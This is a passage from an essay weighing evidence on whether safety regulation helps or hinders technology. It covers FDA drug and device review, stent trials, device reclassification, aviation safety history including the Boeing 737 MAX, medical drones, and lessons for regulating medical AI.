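Philipson and Sun value the gain from faster review at $18 billion to $31 billion, and the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. The $5.6 billion figure matches 56,000 life-years at $100,000 each. At that value, the gains are equivalent to 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, at least three times the maximum loss of 56,000.

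This is the strongest evidence that delay led to deaths, but it covers only the time an application spends at the FDA. The fee law kept the effectiveness requirement, and companies still had to run the trials. The result therefore supports hiring more reviewers but provides little evidence on whether the 1962 standard of proof is too high.

Review deadlines may also cause harm. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. Reviewers who are short of time may settle doubts in the drug's favour. But difficult applications may also be more likely to take until the deadline, which could explain part of the difference. If haste is the cause, an agency would do better to add staff than to tighten deadlines.

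*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2022) returns to the older question with two recent cases. One is a 2017 change to the rules for generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired. More firms then entered the market, and prices fell. Mulligan calculates that buyers gain more from the added competition than they lose because cheaper copies discourage some innovation.

His other case is the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, which he credits with "unprecedented net benefits" to health and to the wider economy. Each month of delay in a pandemic affects nearly everyone, so the size of that benefit is a poor guide to the value of speed for an ordinary drug. The vaccines were also still tested before approval. Pfizer and BioNTech analysed the results of their trial several times while it was running, according to Undark, and the early evidence was strong enough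 to make their vaccine the first available in the United States.

Mulligan also argues that people waiting for an approved treatment often use substitutes, which happens well beyond pandemics. The FDA has no authority over many of these substitutes, and they may be unsafe or useless. A calculation that assumes patients go without treatment will therefore underestimate the harm of delay. British clinicians similarly turned to ChatGPT because they had no approved software.

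### What AI-designed drugs still have to prove

Researchers now use AI to propose new drug molecules and predict how they will behave, which can shorten the search for a candidate. US law requires evidence about what a drug does in patients, however it was designed. A company with an AI-designed molecule must still do laboratory studies, submit a plan for human testing, and show in well-controlled trials that the drug is safe and has the effect the company claims.

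The result could be a growing queue of candidates. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that drug discovery has not sped up nearly as much as mathematics. A computer can check a proof, but someone has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford whose automated laboratories are fully virtual, told Hall that researchers can so far automate only a limited range of physical experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal work is much harder to automate.

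These figures don't show that regulation is holding back cures. The survey covered scientists in many fields, most of them unrelated to drug approval, and recruited them through online panels that may have attracted frequent AI users. Codreanu also told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not assess how good the untested hypotheses were. The backlog does little harm if most of them are poor, and strict testing is then all the more necessary. But if AI makes candidates more likely to work, each month they wait for testing does more harm, and the case for an easier statistical threshold is stronger.

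Better trial design could shorten the wait for new drugs without lowering the standard for approval. In a conventional trial, researchers usually judge the drug on that trial's results alone. Under the FDA's 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trials, they could start from a prior, a summary of what earlier evidence suggests about the drug, and update it with the new results. If the earlier evidence carried as much weight as 100 patients, a trial that would otherwise need 400 might enrol 300. The final trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that the FDA approved in 2022, similarly included data from a smaller, earlier trial in its formal analysis.

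The draft describes other ways to borrow evidence. Trials in brain and pancreatic cancer have supplemented the current control group with control patients from earlier periods, correcting for changes in outcomes over time. Trials in children can draw on adult results if the disease behaves similarly in both, as the agency's reviewers accepted for two diabetes drugs. Researchers can also analyse data as they come in and stop the trial once the answer is clear, although John Scott, an FDA official, told Undark that conventional statistics would have allowed this in the Pfizer trial too.

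Borrowing data from earlier trials would help an AI-designed drug least at the start, because a new molecule has no earlier human trials. Its final trial could use results from its earlier ones, as Rebyota's did. Neither method helps much when a disease develops slowly, because researchers still have to wait years to see whether patients do better.

A developer might also want to use its AI model's prediction as the prior, which would need careful checking. Sander Greenland, a statistician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Undark that researchers sometimes describe a prior as weak when it strongly pushes the result towards the answer they want. A public comment on the draft, posted below Undark's article, proposes that companies show in one table the effect estimated from the prior alone, from the trial alone and from both together. Reviewers could then see how much of the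 evidence came from patients.

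## What happened when medical device rules were tightened or loosened?

Economists who studied the 1962 drug law had to estimate what would have happened without it. Medical devices allow more direct comparisons, because Europe and the United States for years applied different rules to the same products, and because the FDA has often moved types of devices between risk classes. Two large studies of these differences seem to conflict. One concludes that Europe tested heart implants too little. The other finds that lighter rules brought more inventions and competition, and that low-risk devices even became safer.

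### Stents in Europe and the United States

A coronary stent is a small mesh tube that holds open a narrowed heart artery. To sell one in the United States, a firm had to show the FDA that the stent was safe and effective, usually in a large randomised trial. In the European Union, a firm could use any of dozens of private certifiers, which checked safety and performance and accepted smaller trials. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compared the results of the two systems using monthly records of prices and purchases from 788 hospitals between 2004 and 2013.

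European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States ten months later than in Europe, or 17 months later for the more advanced, drug-coated kind. About four in five European stents never reached the United States. In return, American doctors had better evidence. Firms had published a trial for 85% of the stents approved in the United States, typically with about 1,300 patients, but for only 20% of those sold just in Europe, typically with 280 patients.

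Europe and the United States differ in too many ways for these figures to show what testing achieves, so Grennan and Town mainly compared stents sold in Europe that were going through American trials with others sold there that were not. European heart specialists could follow the trials because researchers presented interim results at regular conferences. If those results were useful, doctors should have changed how they used the stents in trials but not how they used the others.

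The data broadly fit this. At launch, doctors seemed about equally unsure of both groups. Over the next two years, use of the stents undergoing American trials rose to about 2.7 times its starting level, relative to the number of patients who received no stent, while use of the other stents rose to about 1.6 times. The market shares of the stents in trials also became much steadier, while those of the others stayed almost as volatile as before. The difference in growth is only suggestive, since a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

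Other evidence supports this explanation. Early results for a new stent called CoStar were promising, but the large American trial found it less effective than existing stents, and its European share fell sharply. Doctors were responding to the trials' results, not just to the fact that a trial was under way. Grennan and Town also looked at the balloons used in the same procedures, which faced similar rules in Europe and the United States. Use of balloons from firms with American trials didn't grow in the same way, as it should have if those firms simply had better sales teams.

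### What the extra trials were worth

Grennan and Town then used the purchasing data to estimate how much doctors dislike uncertainty, and calculated what would happen under different testing rules.

| Testing before sale | Patients who receive a stent after an artery scan | Average loss per stent from choosing one that proves worse than expected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | $1,096 |
| EU requirement | 24.0% | $560 |
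| EU requirement plus 12 months of US-style trials | 27.9% | $348 |
| EU requirement plus 24 months of US-style trials | 29.7% | $252 |

Without any testing, doctors would implant about half as many stents. This is some of the best evidence that a safety constraint can increase use, as Carpenter and colleagues' theory of approval predicts. But the top row of the table is an extrapolation, because every stent in the data had passed at least the European checks. The estimates also assume that prices and the range of stents stay the same.

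Longer trials also delay access and cost the firm money, neither of which the table includes. Grennan and Town put the expense at $1.6 million a month. After allowing for both, they estimated that the best trial length was 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required, and that it would have raised the total value of stents to patients and firms by about 4% to 6%. American policy was already close to this optimum.

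Europe could learn from American trials without paying for them, which reduces the estimated benefit of stricter European rules by more than half. If the United States had relaxed its rules to the European level, the value of stents to Europe would have fallen by 6.4%. A country that approves products quickly may therefore do well partly because another country is testing them. The European Union amended its device rules in 2017 to require more clinical data, which Grennan and Town called "a step in the right direction" in an article for LSE Business Review.

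The stent study's result contrasts with Peltzman's conclusion that the 1962 drug law did more harm than good, but it applies to a narrower question. Both regions already screened stents for basic safety, so the study can't show what would happen if a regulator dropped those checks. It also measures value mainly through the choices of specialists who follow the research closely. In trials, the stents they preferred did tend to lead to fewer repeat procedures. General practitioners choosing an AI tool might be much less informed.

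Grennan and Town also estimate that if monitoring after sale had been as informative as a clinical trial and had cost nothing, extra trials before sale would have been unnecessary and the total value of stents would have risen by 15% to 18%. The upper figure equals about $576 million a year for the United States. In practice, they found no sign that doctors learned anything from ordinary use. Nobody was systematically recording which stent each patient received and how they fared. A regulator that shortened the trials and relied on this monitoring would have lost information from the trials and got none from the monitoring to replace it.

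### When the FDA moved devices to a lower class

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studied what happens when device rules are loosened. The FDA, on its own initiative, moved 12 types of device from Class III, the strictest class, to Class II, including soft contact lenses, digital mammography machines and spinal fusion implants. In 1996 and 1998 it also moved many simpler products, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I, where most devices need no review before sale.

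Rogers used difference-in-differences. Suppose patents for a reclassified device rise by 15 a year, while patents for similar devices that stayed in their class rise by 5. The first device would probably have gained about 5 anyway, so the estimated effect of the rule change is the other 10. The estimate is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Rogers found no sign that patenting in the two groups was diverging in the decade before the changes, and most of his results on innovation held up with three comparison groups. He also left out changes that firms had asked for, since a firm might file a request just when it has a new product ready.

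After device types moved from Class III to Class II, patents rose by about 140%, from eight a year per device type. Submissions of new devices to the FDA rose by about 315%, from one a year. Some of the new submissions were for products that firms had already developed or were selling in Europe. Patents rose more gradually, which suggests that firms had also started new research.

Small and inexperienced firms responded most. Before the change, a newcomer submitted a device of a given type about once every 14 years. Afterwards, it was about once every two years. Submissions rose by roughly 850% among firms with the least experience of FDA review, compared with 50% among those with the most. Cost is a likely reason. Rogers cites a survey of device firms, most of them young, that put the average cost of meeting FDA requirements at $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class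 II device. Costs this high support the argument that safety rules can keep small firms out.

Moving devices from Class II to Class I had a weaker effect on invention. Patents rose by 62% in Rogers's preferred comparison, but this could be due to chance. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%, which is less likely to be due to chance.

Rogers also reports that prices fell by 32% for the medical procedures that used these devices. That estimate is on a logarithmic scale, so the actual fall is about 27%. It covers 15 types of device, many of them generic products such as routine blood tests and hospital mattresses. When medical coders, rather than an AI model, matched devices to procedures, the estimated fall was less than half as large. Prices did not fall after devices moved from Class III to Class II.

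### Did the devices become less safe?

Rogers concludes that moving devices from Class III to Class II had no consistent effect on serious adverse events. In his preferred comparison, however, reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year for each type of device, from a starting level of one every four years. This increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Reported deaths also rose, by about 0.9 a year, though that figure is less certain.

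These are counts, not rates, so they will rise if more patients use a device, even if the device is just as safe as before. Rogers could link only 3 of the 12 device types to the number of procedures, too few to correct for this. The study therefore does not show whether these moves increased the risk to individual patients.

More surprisingly, after devices moved from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations were 61% to 71% lower than the comparison group's trend implied, and deaths may have been 40% to 70% lower. The estimated fall was about 1.8 hospitalisations a year for each type of device, although the starting level was only 0.14. The fall can be larger than the starting level because it is measured against the comparison group, where reports rose steeply. Reports for the reclassified devices did not rise as much.

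In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Matthew Fiedler, a health policy researcher at the Brookings Institution, pointed to a possible flaw in this comparison. He noted that manufacturers' reports entered the FDA's database only in 1996, when many of the reclassifications took place, and that the database contained few reports of any kind before then. The two groups could look alike before 1996 and still differ once the manufacturers' reports were included.

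Fiedler was discussing an earlier version of the study, and the current version addresses some of Fiedler's points. Reports of serious events from sources other than manufacturers also fell. From about seven years after the change, recalls of the reclassified devices fell to around half the level in the comparison group. This makes it more likely that the improvement was real. However, the recall data start only in 2000, so they can't show whether the groups had similar recall rates before the change.

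### Lawsuits as a substitute for review

Rogers has two explanations for how devices could become safer with less review. The first is liability. In the early 1990s, FDA clearance often protected the maker of a Class II device from lawsuits in state courts. A maker whose device moved to Class I lost that protection and had more reason to prevent injuries.

If the liability explanation is right, large firms should respond most because they have more to lose, whereas a small firm facing a huge claim can go bankrupt and leave most of it unpaid. Rogers found that safety improved mainly among larger firms. He also found no measurable change in safety among more than 200 device types that moved to Class I in 2015, most of which had no legal protection to lose. This supports the liability explanation and suggests that the FDA had been reviewing many devices without making them safer.

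In 1996 the Supreme Court weakened the legal protection for Class II devices, including those the FDA never reclassified. Some of the extra pressure on manufacturers may therefore have come from that ruling rather than from reclassification.

Liability also works least well on small newcomers, the firms that benefit most from lighter rules. They account for much of the extra innovation, but they often can't pay for the harm they cause. An AI start-up with few assets would be in the same position. Rogers suggests that regulators require small firms to carry liability insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to check products and charge more for risky ones.

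### Known failures need less testing

Rogers's other explanation is that the devices were mature. Nobody knows all the ways a new type of device can fail. After decades of use, engineers and regulators know most of them and can write standards to prevent those failures, so reviewing each new model adds little.

To test this, Rogers compared the effects of reclassification on older and newer device types. He estimated that moving a type from Class III to Class II no longer raised the share of reported events that were serious once the type was about 30 years old. For moves from Class II to Class I, that age was about 63 years. More than 80% of current Class III types and a quarter of Class II types have passed these ages.

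These thresholds are too rough to use as rules. The first rests on 25 device types, and the second on a weak trend. Fiedler also doubts that the results for Class III apply widely, because the devices the FDA chose to move out of that class were very different from the ones it kept there. For example, a type of heart implant that is 40 years old may still pose dangers that a contact lens does not.

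Device maturity still helps to reconcile the two studies. In Grennan and Town's model, the value of testing depends on how much new products vary in quality. The best policy would have added at most a month of trials to the European requirement if stents had varied half as much, and 18 or 19 months if they had varied twice as much. Stents first reached the American market in 1994 and were still fairly new during the study, so testing them revealed a lot, whereas testing another hospital bed would reveal very little.

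Patients may also urgently need a new product. Grennan and Town calculated that if no stents had been on the market at the start, the best length for an extra trial would have been only seven or eight months, because waiting would have harmed patients more. The case for testing is therefore strongest when a product's quality is uncertain and patients already have a reasonable alternative.

The studies also differ in what they count. Grennan and Town take the supply of new stents as given, so they miss any that firms never developed because trials were too expensive. Rogers measures new inventions, but his cost-benefit estimate leaves out the value of what doctors learn from the evidence that review requires. These omissions may bias the stent study toward strict rules and the reclassification study toward lenient ones.

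### Can software that keeps changing become mature?

Rogers measures a device type's age from its first patent, clinical study or FDA submission. This makes sense for a hospital bed, because this year's model will probably fail in much the same ways as last year's. But an AI program that reads scans may keep its name and purpose while its developer retrains it or replaces the underlying model, so years of experience with the old version may reveal little about how the new one fails.

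The company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software that detect or diagnose disease or identify urgent scans. Under the proposal, a firm that already had 510(k) clearance for one such product could have launched others without review. According to the American College of Radiology (ACR), firms would have had to accept conditions including post-market monitoring, more information for users and limits on where they could distribute the product. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports that the company argued American review was burdensome and unsuited to fast-changing software, and that firms often offered a more limited product in the United States as a result.

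The FDA refused the exemption in April 2026. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency doubted that a firm's success with one product showed that it could develop the next one properly. In one category of this software, the agency had first put on hold every application that it cleared over several years, each time partly because of problems with performance testing or results. Many of those firms had won authorisation for similar software before. This is good evidence that review uncovers weak testing, but it doesn't show how many patients the products would have harmed without review, or how many went without a useful tool during the delay.

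The agency also rejected the claim that radiologists would easily notice if a change made the software worse. In breast screening, a doctor often can't tell whether the AI has found a real cancer until the patient has a biopsy. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, adds that the FDA was concerned about the limits of post-market monitoring. Without good monitoring, hospitals might learn as little from using AI as they did from using stents.

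When the FDA moved devices to Class I in 1998, it looked for products where users could easily detect changes or where changes were unlikely to increase risk. It also wanted to be confident that changes would not turn a product into a new type of device. Radiology AI has trouble meeting either condition. The Radiological Society of North America objected that the exemption would have covered entirely new products built on new architectures, as well as small updates to existing ones.

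Faster testing could help more than an exemption. The FDA suggested that firms use predetermined change control plans. In these plans, a developer describes future changes and how it will test them, and the agency reviews the plan in advance. A developer can also run each new version on thousands of stored scans with known diagnoses, without recruiting patients. In Grennan and Town's model, if trials produced information five times as fast, the best length for an extra trial would fall to between 9 and 12 months, and the benefit of testing would more than double.

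However, stored scans can't show how doctors will respond to the software's advice. General-purpose models are harder to test because they can perform many tasks. A narrow program that stays the same could mature as other devices do. If a developer replaces the model every few months, evidence on each version has to be available before the next one replaces it.

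## Did safety rules hold aviation back or help it grow?

In the 1920s American aircraft makers and airlines asked the government to regulate them, and air travel later became far safer and far more common. Aviation is therefore a natural example for people who think safety constraints enable a technology. But in some cases certification kept safety equipment out of cockpits, and in one case the regulator rejected a safety rule because it expected the rule to lead to more deaths.

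### An industry that asked for rules

At the start of the 1920s no federal law stopped an untrained pilot from carrying passengers in a worn-out aeroplane. TIME's *Aeronautics* summarised an industry body's report on 1922, when about 1,200 civilian aircraft were flying in the United States. Established companies operated half of them and had 12 accidents. "Gypsy" pilots, who bought surplus government planes cheaply and neglected repairs, had 122. Passengers apparently could not tell the difference and assumed every plane was airworthy.

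*Taking Off* (Johnson, 2011) describes how more than fifty executives petitioned the President for federal leadership. Manufacturers hoped that official certificates would weed out unsafe designs and make the public trust the rest. Airlines feared that each state would write its own rules, and wanted the government to build a national network of marked air routes. In a 1921 letter that Johnson quotes, Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, remarked that aviation was the only industry that wanted federal regulation. A lack of insurance was also restricting commercial flying, according to a 1925 trade periodical cited by Bogardus (2005).

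The established firms also had a selfish reason to want rules, since rules would burden the gypsy pilots more than them. Their petition is good evidence that they expected to gain, but weaker evidence that aviation as a whole would. The industry was divided, too. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* describes manufacturers who distrusted one another and lobbyists who often could not agree, and says that defenders of states' rights opposed federal control.

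U.S. Congress' *1926 Air Commerce Act* (1926), passed in May, made it the Secretary of Commerce's duty "to foster air commerce". The government would license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents, but it would also set up air routes and run beacons. The first regulations followed in December, according to *William P. MacCracken, Jr* from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation today. Owners, pilots and mechanics who applied for licences by the following May could keep working until July while officials considered their applications, so the new rules did not halt existing businesses.

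### What followed the 1926 Act

The number of airline passengers in the United States rose from under 6,000 in 1926 to about 173,000 in 1929, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Pioneering Years*. This growth was not due to safety rules alone. A 1925 law had opened airmail routes to private companies, and Congress then increased the payments for carrying mail. Charles Lindbergh's flight to Paris in 1927 set off a rush to invest in aviation, and larger planes entered service.

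Western Air Express came close to testing whether safety alone was enough for an airline to survive. With $180,000 from Harry Guggenheim, a wealthy aviation enthusiast, it tried to support itself on passenger fares. In its first year it carried 5,000 people between Los Angeles and San Francisco with a flawless safety record, but it still could not survive without mail payments. Europe's experience also suggests that money mattered a great deal. Johnson notes that Britain at first refused to subsidise its airlines, and that its two largest carriers suspended flights because they could not compete with subsidised French ones. The British government began paying subsidies in 1921.

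The public was slow to trust flying even after the Act. The Nation ran a cover story in 1930 asking whether it was safe to fly, and Reader's Digest told its readers in 1934 that flying was still dangerous. Passenger numbers had multiplied before these doubts went away, so early growth can't have depended on broad public confidence. That confidence may still have helped turn a service used mostly by businessmen into one that families would use.

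Organised airlines had better accident figures than other flying in this period, but the figures don't isolate the effect of the rules. TIME reported that, by the official odds for late 1929, someone who flew 10,000 miles a year on scheduled airlines might expect to die in an accident in the 106th year, compared with the 37th for someone who took sightseeing trips and other casual flights. For the first half of 1930, TIME's *Aeronautics* gave 282 years for scheduled flights and 36 for the rest. Federal rules covered much of both kinds of flying, so much of the gap probably came from the airlines' better planes, pilots and maintenance.

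Progress was also uneven. According to TIME's *Science* (1940), planes flew a far shorter distance per passenger death in 1936 and 1937 than in 1933. In 1939 nine passengers died in about 733 million passenger-miles, a record that the magazine attributed to a combination of training, supervision, operating rules and technical aids.

This history shows at most that rules and growth were compatible and that firms with money at stake thought they needed the rules. The Act also combined constraints with public services. By January 1929 the government had finished lighting the air route across the country with beacons, which let planes fly it at night. Beacons increase safety without limiting what anyone may do. If they did more for growth than the licences, the closest equivalent for AI would be public spending on shared test data or evaluation centres.

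### Why flying became safer

Arnold Barnett, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has tracked how likely a passenger is to die each time they board a commercial flight anywhere in the world. The figures in the middle column come from MIT News' *Study*, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Period | Boardings for each death | Deaths per billion boardings |
|---|---|---|
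| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | 2,860 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 1,330 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 770 |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 370 |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 127 |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 73 |

Flying became about 39 times safer in half a century. Over roughly the same period, the number of passengers grew about fifteenfold, from 310 million in 1970 to 4.56 billion in 2019, according to UN figures republished in IndexMundi's *World*. In 2025 it was nearly 5 billion. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, counted 387 deaths that year, 260 of them in one accident (*Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*). IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 394.

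If flying were as dangerous as it was in the early 1970s, 5 billion passengers a year would mean about 14,000 deaths, equivalent to a crash killing 270 people every week. Governments and the public would be very unlikely to accept this. Air travel therefore probably had to become safer to reach its present size, although it also needed cheaper tickets and rising incomes.

Nobody can neatly separate the effect of rules on this improvement from that of technology, because rules spread some of the technology. In 1987, for example, Congress required airliners to carry collision-avoidance equipment. Barnett's study measures the trend and doesn't set out to explain it, but he suggests several causes, including collision-avoidance systems, extensive training, and the work of the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents. Jet engines also proved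 more reliable than piston engines, and radar let controllers keep aircraft apart.

Barnett sorts countries into three groups by their aviation safety records. In 2018–2022, passengers in the worst group were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the best. Airlines everywhere buy many of the same aircraft models from the same few manufacturers, so training, maintenance, airports and government inspection must explain much of the gap. ICAO found in its audits that national regulators most often fell short in fixing known problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out inspections. But countries with weak inspectors also tend to have less money for everything else, so the comparison can't show how much inspection contributes.

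Investigators' reports let every airline learn from one airline's crash, but governments had to be pushed into publishing them. The Air Commerce Act made the government investigate accidents, but officials kept the findings secret, which may have satisfied the law without making later flights safer. Randy Johnson (2000), in *The “Rock”*, traces how the press and politicians began demanding disclosure in late 1928 and eventually forced officials to reverse the policy.

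### The Boeing 737 MAX and the price of weak review

In March 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner it had first approved in 1967. Larger engines had changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, the software would force the plane towards the ground.

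On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea after MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight also crashed after MCAS pushed its nose down, killing 157 people.

The FAA had let Boeing do much of the checking under a long-standing system in which some Boeing employees acted on the agency's behalf. By 2016 Boeing was responsible for 87% of the aircraft's certification, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that auditors found the FAA's weak guidance and processes led to a "significant misunderstanding" of the software.

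*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes what went wrong under this arrangement. Boeing was in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus. It did not classify the MCAS software as critical to safety, a label that would have brought closer scrutiny, and it did not tell pilots that MCAS existed. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds, but when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten and called the result "catastrophic". In 2016 a Boeing employee who represented the FAA raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, but the concerns never reached the agency.

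The FAA had long relied on manufacturers' staff, yet the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* notes that the agency has historically had an excellent safety record, so delegation can't be the whole explanation. The danger seems to arise when the regulator no longer understands what it has delegated. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the regulations, which would mean that an unsafe plane had met the rules.

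The FAA's approval of the MAX also resembles 510(k) clearance for medical devices. The agency amended an older aircraft's certificate instead of certifying the MAX from scratch, much as the maker of a new device can point to a predicate. This saves effort when the differences are small, but the most dangerous part of the MAX was one of the differences.

Monitoring after launch failed as well. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out which switches would cut power to the tail control that MCAS was moving. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it. After the crash, the MAX stayed in service for another four and a half months. The FAA grounded it only after a second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. A regulator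 that allows a product to be released early, planning to withdraw it if it proves dangerous, has to be willing to act on the first clear warning.

The 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months (Aviación al Día, *New report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of 737 MAX*, 2021), which cost Boeing billions of dollars (Levin, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*, 2020). A more thorough review would almost certainly have been cheaper for the company, and airlines would have been able to use their planes. In this case, the weaker safety constraint also delayed the plane's benefits.

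### When certification kept safety equipment out

The type of sensor that gave MCAS false readings can also save lives. A wing that meets the air at too steep an angle stalls, or suddenly loses lift, and pilots of small planes often die this way. An angle-of-attack indicator shows them how close they are to a stall. Military jets and airliners had long used the technology, but few small aircraft had. In February 2014 the FAA acknowledged that one reason was the effort and cost of getting approval.

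The FAA then let manufacturers build the indicator to an industry standard and submit a statement that it complied, without going through the full approval meant for essential equipment. The indicator could only supplement existing cockpit instruments, so if it failed, the pilot would still have the airspeed gauge and the stall warning. MCAS, by contrast, could move the plane's controls by itself. The comparison supports Falk's view that tools that advise a professional need less review than tools that replace one, as long as the professional can still check the advice independently. A pilot who came to rely on the indicator alone would lose that protection.

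Small planes themselves faced a similar problem. Detailed design rules, many of them written for older technology, made it expensive to certify anything new, so owners kept flying old aircraft that lacked modern safety features. Congress told the FAA in 2013 to modernise the rules, and the new version, which covers planes with up to 19 passenger seats, took effect in August 2017. The rules now set out what the aircraft must be able to do rather than how to build each part. Manufacturers can propose their own way to show that a plane complies, usually by following an industry standard. The FAA also added requirements on loss of control and on flying in severe ice, so the change did not only loosen the rules. In July 2025 the FAA widened the category of light aircraft that can avoid full certification.

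These reforms are good evidence that a safety constraint can keep out products that would make people safer, but they don't show how many pilots died for lack of those products. New rules for new designs also take decades to change the fleet, so accident statistics won't show for a long time whether the reforms worked.

### Why the FAA does not require child seats

US airlines let a child under two travel on an adult's lap. After a 1989 crash in Iowa killed a toddler whose mother could not hold on to him, the NTSB urged the FAA to require every small child to have their own seat and a proper restraint. The FAA recommends child seats but decided in 2005 not to require them, because some parents would drive rather than buy another ticket, and driving is much more dangerous.

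In 2003, the paediatricians Thomas Newman, Brian Johnston and David Grossman estimated that the requirement would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in air crashes. If more than about 5% to 10% of the affected families drove instead, the extra deaths on the road would outnumber the deaths prevented in the air. Even if no families switched to driving, each death prevented would cost about $6.4 million for every dollar the rule added to a family's round trip. At $200 a trip, saving one child would cost about $1.3 billion.

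The conclusion depends on how families react to the price, which the paper assumed rather than observed. The NTSB doubted that enough of them would drive to cancel out the benefit. A rule that made airlines provide the seat free would also give families less reason to drive, although airlines might then raise everyone's fares. The reasoning still applies well beyond aviation, as the British clinicians who turned to ChatGPT show. A regulator needs to know what people will use instead of a restricted product, and how dangerous that is.

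### Medical drones in Rwanda and the United States

In October 2016 Rwanda's government began using drones from Zipline, an American company, to carry blood to hospitals. The drones fly far beyond the sight of any operator. Marie Paul Nisingizwe and colleagues reported the results in The Lancet Global Health in 2022, using 12,733 orders from 20 health facilities between 2017 and 2019. A drone delivery took 50 minutes on average, at least 79 minutes less than the estimated time by road. About seven fewer units of blood also expired each month, a fall of 67% after a year, because hospitals could order blood when they needed it and keep less in store.

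The study compared hospitals' records before and after the drones arrived, so other improvements in the blood service could explain part of the change. Faster delivery can save a woman who is bleeding after childbirth, but the study measured speed and waste, not deaths, so it doesn't show how often that happened.

The United States moved more slowly. Its 2016 rules for small drones required the operator to keep the aircraft in sight unless the FAA granted a waiver. Companies that wanted to deliver goods over longer distances needed further approval, similar to an airline's. Some medical flights went ahead, including UPS flights that began carrying samples across a hospital campus in North Carolina in 2019, but each operator had to get permission for its own flights. In August 2025, almost nine years after the first deliveries in Rwanda, the FAA published a proposed rule for routine flights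 beyond the operator's sight, known as Part 108. It would replace individual waivers with standard permits and certificates, and hold companies responsible for the safety of their whole operation.

Rwanda has hilly roads and little air traffic, so each drone flight brought a large benefit at a low risk. Most American hospitals keep their own blood and have good roads, and their drones would share the sky with many more private planes and helicopters. American patients therefore did not necessarily lose what Rwandans gained, and a cautious American regulator and a bold Rwandan one could both have been right at first. These differences do less to justify the nine years the American regulator took to propose a general rule, since operators were gaining experience with drones abroad throughout that time.

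### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Aviation learns from its failures because everyone can see them. A crash leaves wreckage and flight recorders, and an independent agency can spend a year or more finding the cause. Crashes are also rare enough to examine each one in detail. ICAO counted four fatal accidents in 38 million flights in 2025. American pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, so investigators hear about many dangers before anyone is hurt.

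Most failures of medical or educational AI would leave no such trace. If software misses a tumour, the patient may find out a year later, and the doctor may reasonably think it was too small to see. A pupil who learns little from an AI tutor gets a poor mark, which nobody investigates and which could equally be due to the teacher, the textbook or a bad night's sleep. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, whereas the people who build or choose an AI tool rarely bear the consequences of its errors.

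Delay can also do more harm in medicine than it did in aviation. In the 1920s someone who didn't trust aeroplanes could take the train and arrive safely, so strict rules were little hardship for most travellers. A patient in a town without a specialist may have no comparable alternative to AI.

Hospitals and schools could find more of AI's failures if they checked for them. A hospital could record which version of a program read each scan and compare a sample of its results with what doctors later found. A school could regularly test pupils without the AI tutor. Without such checks, a rule requiring developers to report known failures will achieve little, because most failures will never be discovered.

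## Do approval rules decide how fast AI reaches patients?

Drugs, stents and airliners all need approval before they can be sold, but much medical AI does not. If approval were the main thing slowing medical AI, exempt tools would spread faster than regulated ones, and regulated ones would be widely used soon after clearance. American data fit the first prediction better than the second.

### What needs approval

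Chambers' legal guide *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026) notes that the FDA generally does not regulate administrative software. Ambient scribes have therefore mostly reached clinics without FDA review, unlike software that diagnoses or treats.

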